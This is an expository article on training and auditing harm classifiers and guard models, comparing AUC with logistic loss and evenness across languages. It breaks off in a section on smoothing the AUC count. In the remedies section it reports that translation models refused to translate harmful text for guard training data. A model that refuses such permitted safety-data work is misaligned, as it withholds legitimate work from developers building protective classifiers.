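# Training harm classifiers to maximise AUC, overall and evenly across user populations

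## Harm classifiers, AUC and the logistic loss

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a message, prompt or reply is to be harmful. Online platforms run harm classifiers on comments and posts. Companies that deploy chatbots run them on what users type and what the chatbot replies. A classifier used with a chatbot is called a guard model, and it is usually a language model fine-tuned for the task. In both settings, one classifier has to serve people who write in many languages, from many places and about many groups.

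Developers often judge a harm classifier by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, but train it on the logistic loss, which measures how far each score, read as a probability, is from the correct label. The two measures tend to improve together, but not always, and a classifier can do well on either while working badly for a particular user population.

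### Scores and thresholds

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free classifier for outside developers. For each of 13 categories of harm, such as harassment or violence, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag, which is true when the score is at or above a threshold. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not. OpenAI keeps its own thresholds internal (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026), but developers can apply theirs to the scores. According to the guide, these may need recalibrating when the underlying model changes.

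Many guard models answer with a word, "safe" or "unsafe", and a score has to come from one step earlier. Before it picks a word, a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every candidate. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work in converting the two relevant logits into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

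The right-hand form is the logistic function of the gap between the logits, which gives the logistic loss its name. Ding and colleagues' own classifier outputs a risk score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A message that scores 50 would be flagged under the strict and moderate settings but not under the loose one.

A harmful example is called a positive and a harmless one a negative. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful examples the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either.

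### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a classifier scores seven messages. The three harmful ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four harmless ones get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Moving the threshold down through the scores gives these rates:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 |
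| 0.2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all possible thresholds, and AUC is the area under this curve. The name comes from military radar, and *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (Yang and Ying, 2022) dates the method's development for radar operators to 1941.

In the seven-message example, each of the four harmless messages takes up a vertical strip one quarter wide under the curve. The height of the curve over each strip is the share of harmful messages that score higher than that harmless message. The height is 1/3 over the strip for the message at 0.7, because only one of the three harmful messages, the one at 0.9, scores higher. The height is 1 over the other three strips. The area is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 10/12, or about 0.83.

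Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three harmful and four harmless messages make 12 pairs. The message at 0.9 outscores all four harmless ones, and the messages at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore three. That is 10 correctly ordered pairs out of 12. (A tie counts as half a correct pair.)

The agreement is general. Draw a harmless message at random and call its score *t*. The true-positive rate at threshold *t* is the chance that a random harmful message lands above it, leaving ties aside. Averaging that chance over all harmless messages gives the area under the curve, which Yang and Ying write as

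$$\text{AUC} = \int \text{TPR}(t)\, p_-(t)\, dt = \Pr(s_+ > s_-)$$

where $p_-$ is the distribution of harmless scores, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates harmful from harmless perfectly. Scores assigned at random give an expected AUC of 0.5.

AUC doesn't depend on how common harm is, which is part of its appeal. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released about 1.8 million online comments, 8% of which human raters marked as toxic. A classifier that scored every comment zero and flagged nothing would be right 92% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5 because every toxic comment would tie with every non-toxic one.

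AUC also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If we square all seven scores, the harmful messages get 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16, and the harmless ones get 0.49, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so the same 10 pairs are correct and AUC is still 0.83. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves AUC unchanged in the same way. Decisions at a fixed threshold do change. A threshold of 0.5 flagged three messages before the squaring and flags one after it. The operator has to move the threshold to 0.25 to get the old decisions back.

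### The logistic loss

Ranking is one thing that scores can get right, and their size is another. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, keep the two apart: AUC evaluates the order of positives and negatives, while calibration concerns whether a forecast of 0.8 goes with an event that happens about 80% of the time. The logistic loss responds to both. For *n* examples with labels $y_i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and scores $p_i$, it is

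$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each message. A harmful message adds −log *p* to the sum and a harmless one adds −log(1 − *p*), so a confident correct score adds almost nothing and a confident wrong one adds a lot. With natural logarithms, a harmful message scored 0.9 adds 0.11, and one scored 0.01 adds 4.6.

The seven original scores have a logistic loss of 0.489. After squaring, the loss rises to 0.555, although AUC has not moved.

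Suppose a second model gives the three harmful messages scores of 0.54, 0.53 and 0.52, and the four harmless ones 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. Every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one, so the model's AUC is 1. But its logistic loss is 0.663, because all its scores are close to one half. A developer who picks the model with the lower loss would therefore pick the first one, whose AUC is 0.83.

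That example overstates the conflict a little, because an increasing transformation could stretch the second model's scores towards 0 and 1 and bring its logistic loss close to zero without changing the order. Rescaling can't remove every conflict, though. Take ten harmful and ten harmless messages. Model C gives a score of 1 to five of the harmful messages and 1/3 to the remaining fifteen. Model D gives 0.8 to eight harmful and two harmless messages, and 0.2 to two harmful and eight harmless ones. Both models are calibrated on these twenty messages, so rescaling can't lower their loss; of the fifteen that C scores at 1/3, for instance, exactly five are harmful. C has the lower loss, 0.477 against 0.500, but also the lower AUC, 0.75 against 0.80. The five messages that C scores at 1 add nothing to its logistic loss, but they raise its AUC only by ranking above the harmless messages, however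 certain their scores are.

*Optimizing Classifier Performance via an Approximation to the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Statistic* (2003) showed that minimising cross entropy, another name for the logistic loss, does not necessarily maximise AUC. Cortes and Mohri (2003), in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, made a similar point about the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. They found that AUC rises with accuracy on average, but varies noticeably around that average when one class is much larger than the other or when errors are frequent.

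It is less clear how often the gap matters in practice. The broadest recent count comes from biomedical data. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) ranked up to 23 models on each of 48 yes-or-no prediction tasks, once by AUC and once by logistic loss. The top model differed on 28 tasks. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.608, where 1 would mean identical order. It was 0.705 on tasks with fairly balanced classes and 0.489 on imbalanced ones. The lower figure is more relevant to harm classifiers, because harmful messages are usually a small minority.

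Some of those 28 changes at the top probably reflect near-ties. The leader also changed on 19 tasks when Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues replaced AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure whose rankings correlate with AUC's at 0.926. The benchmark compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether training the same model on a different loss would have raised its AUC.

### Strata and three kinds of AUC

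A stratum is one of the populations into which an analyst divides the data, such as a language, a region, a user group or a hospital. Within-stratum AUC uses only pairs in which the positive and negative come from the same stratum, while cross-stratum AUC uses pairs in which they come from different strata. Adjusted AUC is the average of the within-stratum AUCs, weighted by each stratum's share of the positives. It equals the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one from the same stratum.

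The seven messages show how far these can diverge. Say that the harmful message at 0.9 and the harmless one at 0.7 are in Spanish, and the other five are in English. The 12 pairs then split up as follows:

| Harmful message in | Harmless message in | Pairs | Correctly ordered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish | English | 3 | 3 | 1 |
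| English | Spanish | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is perfect within each language, so adjusted AUC is 1. Pooled AUC is still 0.83, because Spanish messages generally score higher and the harmless Spanish message scores above two harmful English ones. No single threshold separates harmful from harmless messages in both languages, because the threshold must lie between 0.3 and 0.4 for English and between 0.7 and 0.9 for Spanish.

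Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove that pooled AUC is always such a weighted average over combinations of strata, each weighted by its share of the pairs. Their toy example, with six cases in two clusters, shows the opposite problem. Pooled AUC is 0.89, but AUC inside one cluster is 0.5, no better than chance. The logistic loss on all the data is simply the average of the strata's losses, weighted by their size.

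The pattern in the Spanish and English messages also occurs in real harm classifiers. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, on simple template sentences, some of which contained the word "homosexual". Among the sentences containing that word, the classifier separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. When they compared the harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test, AUC fell to 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

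The idea of adjusting AUC for strata comes from medicine, where the strata are often hospitals. In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) simulated a diagnostic marker that was equally accurate at two centres but ran higher among healthy patients at one of them. When 36% of patients were sick at one centre and 83% at the other, the pooled ROC curve overstated the marker's accuracy. When 50% were sick at both, the pooled curve understated its accuracy. Pooling harm data can also mislead. In the human-labelled comments that Borkan and colleagues released, raters found 28% of those mentioning homosexuality toxic, compared with 8% overall, so a classifier could raise its pooled AUC just by scoring every such comment a little higher.

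### The two questions in dispute

Developers who judge a classifier by AUC can train it directly to increase the share of correctly ordered pairs. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, support this approach in medicine, arguing that it matches the training objective to the intended use. But the share of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so developers have to minimise a smooth substitute, known as a pairwise surrogate loss. There are also very many pairs, roughly 240 billion in the 1.8 million comments above. As recently as 2026, *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* examined whether severe ranking mistakes change the model's parameters in a useful way when training proceeds in small batches. Developers who stay with the logistic loss avoid these difficulties and get scores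 that they can try to read as probabilities. They may give up some AUC, and how much is an empirical question.

The other question is whether to train for evenness across strata. Meisner and colleagues propose subtracting a variance penalty from the training objective, which grows with the spread of the within-stratum AUCs around their average. They designed it so that a combination of blood and urine markers would perform similarly across hospitals. The machine learning paper *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) collects constraints that require either within-stratum or cross-stratum AUCs to be equal between groups. The choice between within-stratum and cross-stratum AUCs matters a good deal. For the seven messages in English and Spanish, both within-stratum AUCs are 1, so the variance penalty is zero and both misordered cross-language pairs would remain.

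## How harm classifiers are trained and audited across languages and user groups

CREST, HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard, three multilingual harm classifiers released in 2025 and 2026, are trained on individual labelled messages, not pairs. Their developers try to even out performance across languages by changing the training data, and they check the result with F1, which depends on the classification threshold. This limits how far the case for AUC training applies to them, because a better ranking improves F1 only if the threshold is well chosen.

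### Two designs

An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small output layer turns those numbers into a score. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a classifier for 100 languages by adding an output layer to XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages. The layer gives one value for "safe" and one for "unsafe", which become a probability by the same formula that Ding and colleagues apply to a guard model's logits. Bansal and Mishra don't name their loss, but the software library they used defaults to cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. They used F1 on held-out data to decide when to stop training.

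A generative guard model reads the message and writes a verdict, without a separate output layer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters that write one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a category of harm. The guards in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) write "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", followed by a category. PolyGuard, a slightly older guard for 17 languages, is also generative.

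Developers train these models with the loss that language models normally use, which penalises a low probability on each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). For a message *x* and a correct label made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

This is closer to the logistic loss than it looks. Take a guard whose whole verdict is one token, "safe" or "unsafe", and let *m* be the total probability that the model puts on those two words. For a harmful message the loss is

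$$-\log p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = -\log p_{\text{unsafe}} - \log m$$

where $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the two-way probability that Ding and colleagues compute from the logits. The first term is the logistic loss. The second pushes the model to answer with one of the two permitted words, and it almost vanishes once the model has learned the format. Longer labels such as HaloGuard's add further terms for the category. In both designs, then, the training signal rewards a confident correct label on each message and never compares a harmful message with a harmless one.

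### Getting a score from a written verdict

Computing AUC or any pairwise loss requires a numerical score for every message. For a guard with two verdicts, the probability normalised over those verdicts can serve as this score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting a guard to local language use, describes a similar method based on the log-probability of the verdict's first token.

When a guard model has three verdicts, the auditor has to choose how to score the middle one. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The natural score for the strict mode is the combined probability of "controversial" and "unsafe", while for the loose mode it is the probability of "unsafe" alone. These two scores can rank messages differently, so one model can have two different AUCs on the same data. Suppose message A gets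 0.5 for unsafe and 0.1 for controversial, and message B gets 0.3 and 0.5. A ranks higher on the loose score (0.5 against 0.3), and B ranks higher on the strict score (0.8 against 0.6).

HaloGuard's 75 labels create a different problem. It returns a confidence only for the label it outputs, but the probability of harm may be spread over several labels. If a prompt gets 0.4 for safe, 0.3 for fraud and 0.3 for hacking, the most likely label is "safe", although the total probability of harm is 0.6. To compute AUC, an auditor would have to multiply the token probabilities within each unsafe label, then add up the results. HaloGuard's developers instead set a separate threshold for each label.

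An auditor who sees only the written verdicts can still compute a crude AUC by counting each tie as half a correct pair. This AUC equals (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2 and ignores any ordering among messages with the same verdict. A developer with the model's weights can do much better by using the gap between the two logits. That gap changes smoothly with the model's parameters, as an encoder's output does, so the developer could train a generative guard on a pairwise loss too.

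### Audits at a fixed threshold

Most published audits of guard models report F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. With TP for harmful messages flagged, FP for harmless messages flagged and FN for harmful messages missed, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The usual multilingual test is PolyGuardPrompts. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for chatbot replies, it has 29,053 items, made up of the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. Languages are easier to compare because they all have the same mix of topics. *PGuard* (November 2026) still ranks guards on this benchmark by F1.

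*HaloGuard 1.0* is more informative than most, because it gives false-positive and false-negative rates as well. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Languages | False positives, 0.8B | False negatives, 0.8B | F1, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | False negatives, 4B | F1, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 | 88.6 |
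| Arabic | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 88.2 |
| Ten European languages | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 91.6 |
| Hindi | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 9.3 | 67.0 |
| Thai | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 12.0 | 68.4 |
| Average | 23.9 | 1.9 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 88.0 |

The original table labels the Hindi row "Indic" and the Thai row "Southeast Asian", but PolyGuardPrompts contains only one language from each group, and the averages in the last row are correct only if each group counts as one language. The text also compares these rows with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks. On PolyGuardPrompts, the smaller guard flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts, which is more than in the European languages, and the outliers are Hindi and Thai.

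These guards are worse than their F1 scores suggest. The three figures in each row are consistent if about 43% of the prompts are harmful. At that rate, a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 60, only six points below the smaller model's 66.2 in Hindi.

Even so, these figures don't establish that HaloGuard ranks Hindi prompts badly. Suppose its verdicts come from one score and one threshold. In Hindi, 94.2% of harmful prompts are above the threshold and 31.5% of harmless ones are below it, so at least 0.942 × 0.315, or 30%, of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt are in the right order. Similarly, at least 0.058 × 0.685, or 4%, are in the wrong order. In the remaining pairs, both prompts are on the same side of the threshold, and the error rates don't determine their order. Within-language AUC for Hindi could therefore be anything from 0.30 to 0.96. The same calculation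 for English gives 0.78 to above 0.99. Because the ranges overlap, Hindi might need a better ranking or merely a higher threshold.

Moving the threshold can change F1 a great deal. On OpenAI's moderation test set of English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another set of English prompts, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* picks the better mode for each of seven benchmarks and reports an average of 90.0; using strict mode throughout would give 86.2. *HaloGuard 2.0* estimates that tuning thresholds separately for each benchmark adds about three points of F1. It uses one rule for all benchmarks, though the rule's thresholds were chosen on those same benchmarks.

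Switching Qwen3Guard between strict and loose mode can change its F1 score about as much as switching languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for the largest Qwen3Guard model of 85.7 to 89.8 across languages in strict mode and 80.8 to 86.7 in loose mode.

Some test sets contain no harmless messages. Bansal and Mishra report CREST's average F1 over six benchmarks for English and for 11 languages that were not in its training data. Four of the six benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them, and AUC is undefined because there are no pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compare. Across all six, the larger CREST model averages 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in the other languages. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, which has both kinds of prompt, it scores 85.2 in English,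 78.3 in Hausa and 78.0 in Icelandic. The gap between English and Icelandic is about 7 points on Aegis 2.0, compared with 3.7 points on the six-benchmark average.

### African languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guards on languages that most developers had left out. They started with questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question, and other models generated one dialogue that followed the policy and one that broke it. The researchers then machine-translated the policies and dialogues into African languages and discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test items in ten languages. For each item, a guard decides whether the dialogue breaks the policy. The table gives F1 for five guards and, in the last row, a general-purpose model.

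| Model | All in English | English policy, African-language dialogue | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The low English scores of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are probably due in part to the task, since both apply fixed categories of harm, whereas the two gpt-oss-safeguard models can take a new policy as input. PolyGuard's scores are the most even of the six across the three settings, so a measure of evenness alone would rank it first even though it has the lowest score in English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports a similar contrast on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. WildGuard's F1 drops from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in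 Arabic, while Llama Guard 3's drops from 50.0 to 46.6.

When everything was in the African language, the guards and other models misclassified 24% of items in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The order of the languages with the highest error rates is uncertain because Nyanja has only 39 test items. For any one model, a 44% error rate on that many items has a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points, compared with about ±4 points for Swahili, which has 435 items. Any method that compares languages by AUC, or trains on the differences, will have the same shortage of data.

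### Perspective API, a classifier judged by AUC

The clearest example of an audit by AUC is *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). It describes a model behind Perspective, the free toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit has offered since 2017. Lees and colleagues trained the model on the logistic loss, with 38 million comments, mostly in English, and tested it on 1.3 million comments spread roughly evenly over 12 languages. The data came from live traffic that Jigsaw had translated, and human annotators labelled it. They mainly compared models by AUC in each language, which is within-stratum AUC with languages as the strata. The middle column below shows a more conventional encoder that they had pretrained on online comments, and the right-hand column shows the model that Jigsaw deployed for ten new languages in December 2021.

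| Language | Earlier encoder | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.974 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.832 | 0.968 |
| Dutch | 0.842 | 0.947 |
| Czech | 0.881 | 0.934 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.916 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.908 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.907 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.896 |
| Polish | 0.853 | 0.896 |
| Portuguese | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.819 |
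| Average | 0.840 | 0.919 |

The deployed model's AUC was 0.005 lower than the earlier encoder's in English but 0.247 higher in Japanese, so a developer who looked only at English would have kept the earlier encoder. The standard deviation of AUC across the 12 languages fell from 0.079 to 0.043. A variance penalty is meant to produce this kind of improvement, but Lees and colleagues got it by changing the model's architecture and pretraining.

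Lees and colleagues found something similar for demographic groups. In earlier research on English comments that mention such groups, a small model trained in the standard way had reached 92.2% accuracy overall but 56.0% on the worst-served group. A training objective that focuses on the worst-served group raised that group's accuracy to 70.0% but lowered overall accuracy to 89.9%. The smaller model from Lees and colleagues, trained without such an objective, reached 94.2% overall and 82.6% on the worst-served group. They suspect that much of the gain comes from more multilingual training and a model larger than the earlier one. A fairness objective might still improve their model, but the comparison suggests that building a better model can help the worst-served group more than adding such an objective.

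AUC calculated separately for each language does not compare scores between languages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective could rank Hindi comments perfectly and still miss most Hindi abuse at a threshold that suits English. Lees and colleagues compared across groups for identity terms, using the method of Borkan and colleagues on about 2 million template sentences. AUC was 0.5 or lower when they compared harmless sentences containing the Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual" with toxic sentences without it. Borkan and colleagues had found the same problem in English three years earlier.

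If developers judge a system by AUC, training it on AUC would align the training objective with the test. The benefit is less direct for HaloGuard, Qwen3Guard and CREST, which are judged by F1, because someone must choose a threshold before a better ranking can improve F1. *TWGuard* is a partial exception because its developers report both F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold.

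### Remedies for weak languages

When a classifier performs poorly in a language, developers usually start by translating training data into that language. The Qwen Team translated its data into 15 additional languages for a guard that supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English still make up almost half of the 1.19 million examples. HaloGuard's developers translated theirs into 46 languages. Some of the translation models refused to translate harmful text, and one refusal, written in Swahili, entered the data labelled as harmless. In a trial on Amharic, the model checking whether translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones, so the developers turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

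The balance between harmful and harmless examples matters as much as the amount of data. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not harmless ones, so it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers responded by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic. By contrast, when the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model began to pass borderline prompts that it had previously flagged.

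Probability theory explains why. The odds that a message is harmful are the odds before reading it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

If a developer doubles the number of harmless Hindi examples, an ideal classifier trained on the logistic loss will halve the predicted odds of harm for every Hindi message. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.33, and 0.8 becomes 0.67. The order of Hindi messages stays the same, and so does AUC within Hindi, but the change affects where they rank relative to English messages and how many cross a shared threshold. Real classifiers also learn from the extra examples, so AUC within Hindi can change too. Rebalancing still acts mainly on cross-language AUC, while a variance penalty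 on within-language AUCs acts on ranking within each language.

Cross-language transfer is the easiest remedy, because it needs no training data in the language where the classifier is weak. To choose CREST's training languages, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's representations of the prompts in each language, and grouped the languages into eight clusters. They took one or two widely used languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and trained on translations of a single English dataset with 30,000 examples. In a separate test, a model trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a model trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on Sindhi.

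Those averages include the four benchmarks without harmless prompts, so a classifier can score higher just by flagging more prompts. That seems to have happened when Bansal and Mishra added Chinese training data to the Hindi model. Average F1 on six South Asian languages rose from 86.3 to 87.6, and they concluded that the two languages complement each other. But F1 rose on all four harmful-only benchmarks and fell on the two that include harmless prompts, from 81.3 to 80.6 and from 72.4 to 69.9. A classifier that flagged more prompts of both kinds would produce this pattern. AUC on the two mixed benchmarks would have helped to show whether the model ranked prompts better or only had a lower threshold.

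### The end of Perspective and the duty to report

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will offer no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers have used it to measure abuse on social media, filter training data for language models and grade those models' output.

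Perspective API's toxicity scores were never stable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a well-known set of prompts and found that the average toxicity score had fallen by 34%. A uniform fall would not have changed AUC, which depends only on how the prompts are ranked. But Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic while 232 went the other way. Every prompt in the first group had scored higher than every prompt in the second and now scored lower, so the ranking had changed as well.

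Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to compute Perspective's AUC on the labelled datasets and compare a new classifier with it, but they won't be able to use Perspective to score new messages or test other languages. Other tools aren't exact substitutes. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that, on a sample of tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor's performance to be validated and published separately for each language it supports.

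Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online services, except small firms, to publish content moderation reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by each official language of the member states. Neither article names a metric, so an error rate at the platform's own threshold would seem to be enough, and a regulator could not calculate AUC from it. The breakdown also covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which exclude Hindi, Thai and all ten African languages in UbuntuGuard.

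## The case for training on the pairwise metric

CREST, HaloGuard, Qwen3Guard and Perspective were all trained on one labelled message at a time. Supporters of AUC training argue that if people will use a model's scores to rank messages, for instance to decide which reports a moderator reads first, training should reward good ranking instead. They add that when a model is too simple to represent the true probability of harm, the fit with the lowest logistic loss may rank messages badly.

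### When the best fit ranks badly

No score can rank cases better than the true probability of harm, which, as Meisner and colleagues note, gives the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate. A developer with enough data and a model that can learn this probability therefore loses no AUC by training on the logistic loss. If the model can't learn it, training on the logistic loss can produce a worse ranking than training on the pairwise metric.

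In an extreme case, a classifier's only input is the number of swear words in a message, *x*, and its score is $wx + b$. Four harmful messages contain two swear words each. Three harmless messages contain one each, and a fourth, which quotes song lyrics, contains ten. Only the sign of *w* affects AUC. If *w* is positive, 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and AUC is 0.75. If *w* is negative, AUC is 0.25. Logistic regression gives a negative *w*, because with a single input the slope has the same sign as the harmful average minus the harmless average. The message quoting lyrics raises the harmless average to 3.25 swear words, above the harmful average of 2.

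A developer who maximised AUC over the same scores would pick a positive *w*. Meisner and colleagues call direct maximisation optimal in the sense that it finds the best ranking within the class of models under consideration, whether or not any of them is correct. They also point out that a combination of markers chosen this way has an AUC at least as high as any single marker in it. A combination fitted by likelihood has no such guarantee, and the swear-word classifier shows how low its AUC can be.

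Chen and Huang, in *Maximizing Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for Biomarker Combination*, simulate a less contrived failure, using a disease with two subtypes. Two thirds of patients have raised levels of the first two markers, and the rest have a raised level of only the third. Logistic regression adds the markers with fixed weights, so it can't represent "high on the first two, or high on the third". Harm has a similar structure, since the words that indicate harassment have little in common with those that indicate instructions for violence, and a single harm score has to cover both.

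How far this carries over depends on the classifier. A small output layer on a frozen encoder has much the same limits as Chen and Huang's regression, but a fine-tuned language model with billions of parameters could easily learn that two swear words in a message are a bad sign while ten in a song are not.

### Origins in machine learning and medicine

The early machine learning argument for training on AUC was against minimising the error rate, not the logistic loss. Cortes and Mohri observed that reordering the messages above the threshold can change AUC without changing any decision. They calculated the average AUC over all rankings with a given number of mistakes of each kind. This average is one minus the mean of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which is also the crude AUC that an auditor can compute from written verdicts.

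A classifier that makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, has a 5% error rate, but the average AUC depends on the type of mistake. It is 0.97 if all 50 are false alarms and 0.75 if all 50 are missed harmful messages. Cortes and Mohri treated every ranking with the same number of mistakes as equally likely. They acknowledged that examples with very high or very low scores might be less likely to be mistakes, but saw no way to justify assuming so in general.

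RankBoost combines many crude rankings to reduce the number of misordered pairs. On a yeast dataset, it reached a higher AUC than an earlier method that improves AUC step by step in a decision tree (0.785 versus 0.733), but its yes-or-no decisions were much less accurate (45% versus 71%).

According to Yang and Ying, a 2003 paper by Yan, Dodier and colleagues was probably the first to maximise AUC by gradient descent. It approximated the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which is another name for the share of correctly ordered pairs. In biostatistics, Chen and Huang credit Pepe and colleagues with suggesting in 2006 that researchers combine markers by maximising AUC on the data, as a more robust choice than logistic regression when the logistic model is wrong.

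### Smoothing the count

On a set of $n_+$ harmful and $n_-$ harmless messages, AUC is a count of correctly ordered pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} \mathbf{1}\big[s_i^+ > s_j^-\big]$$

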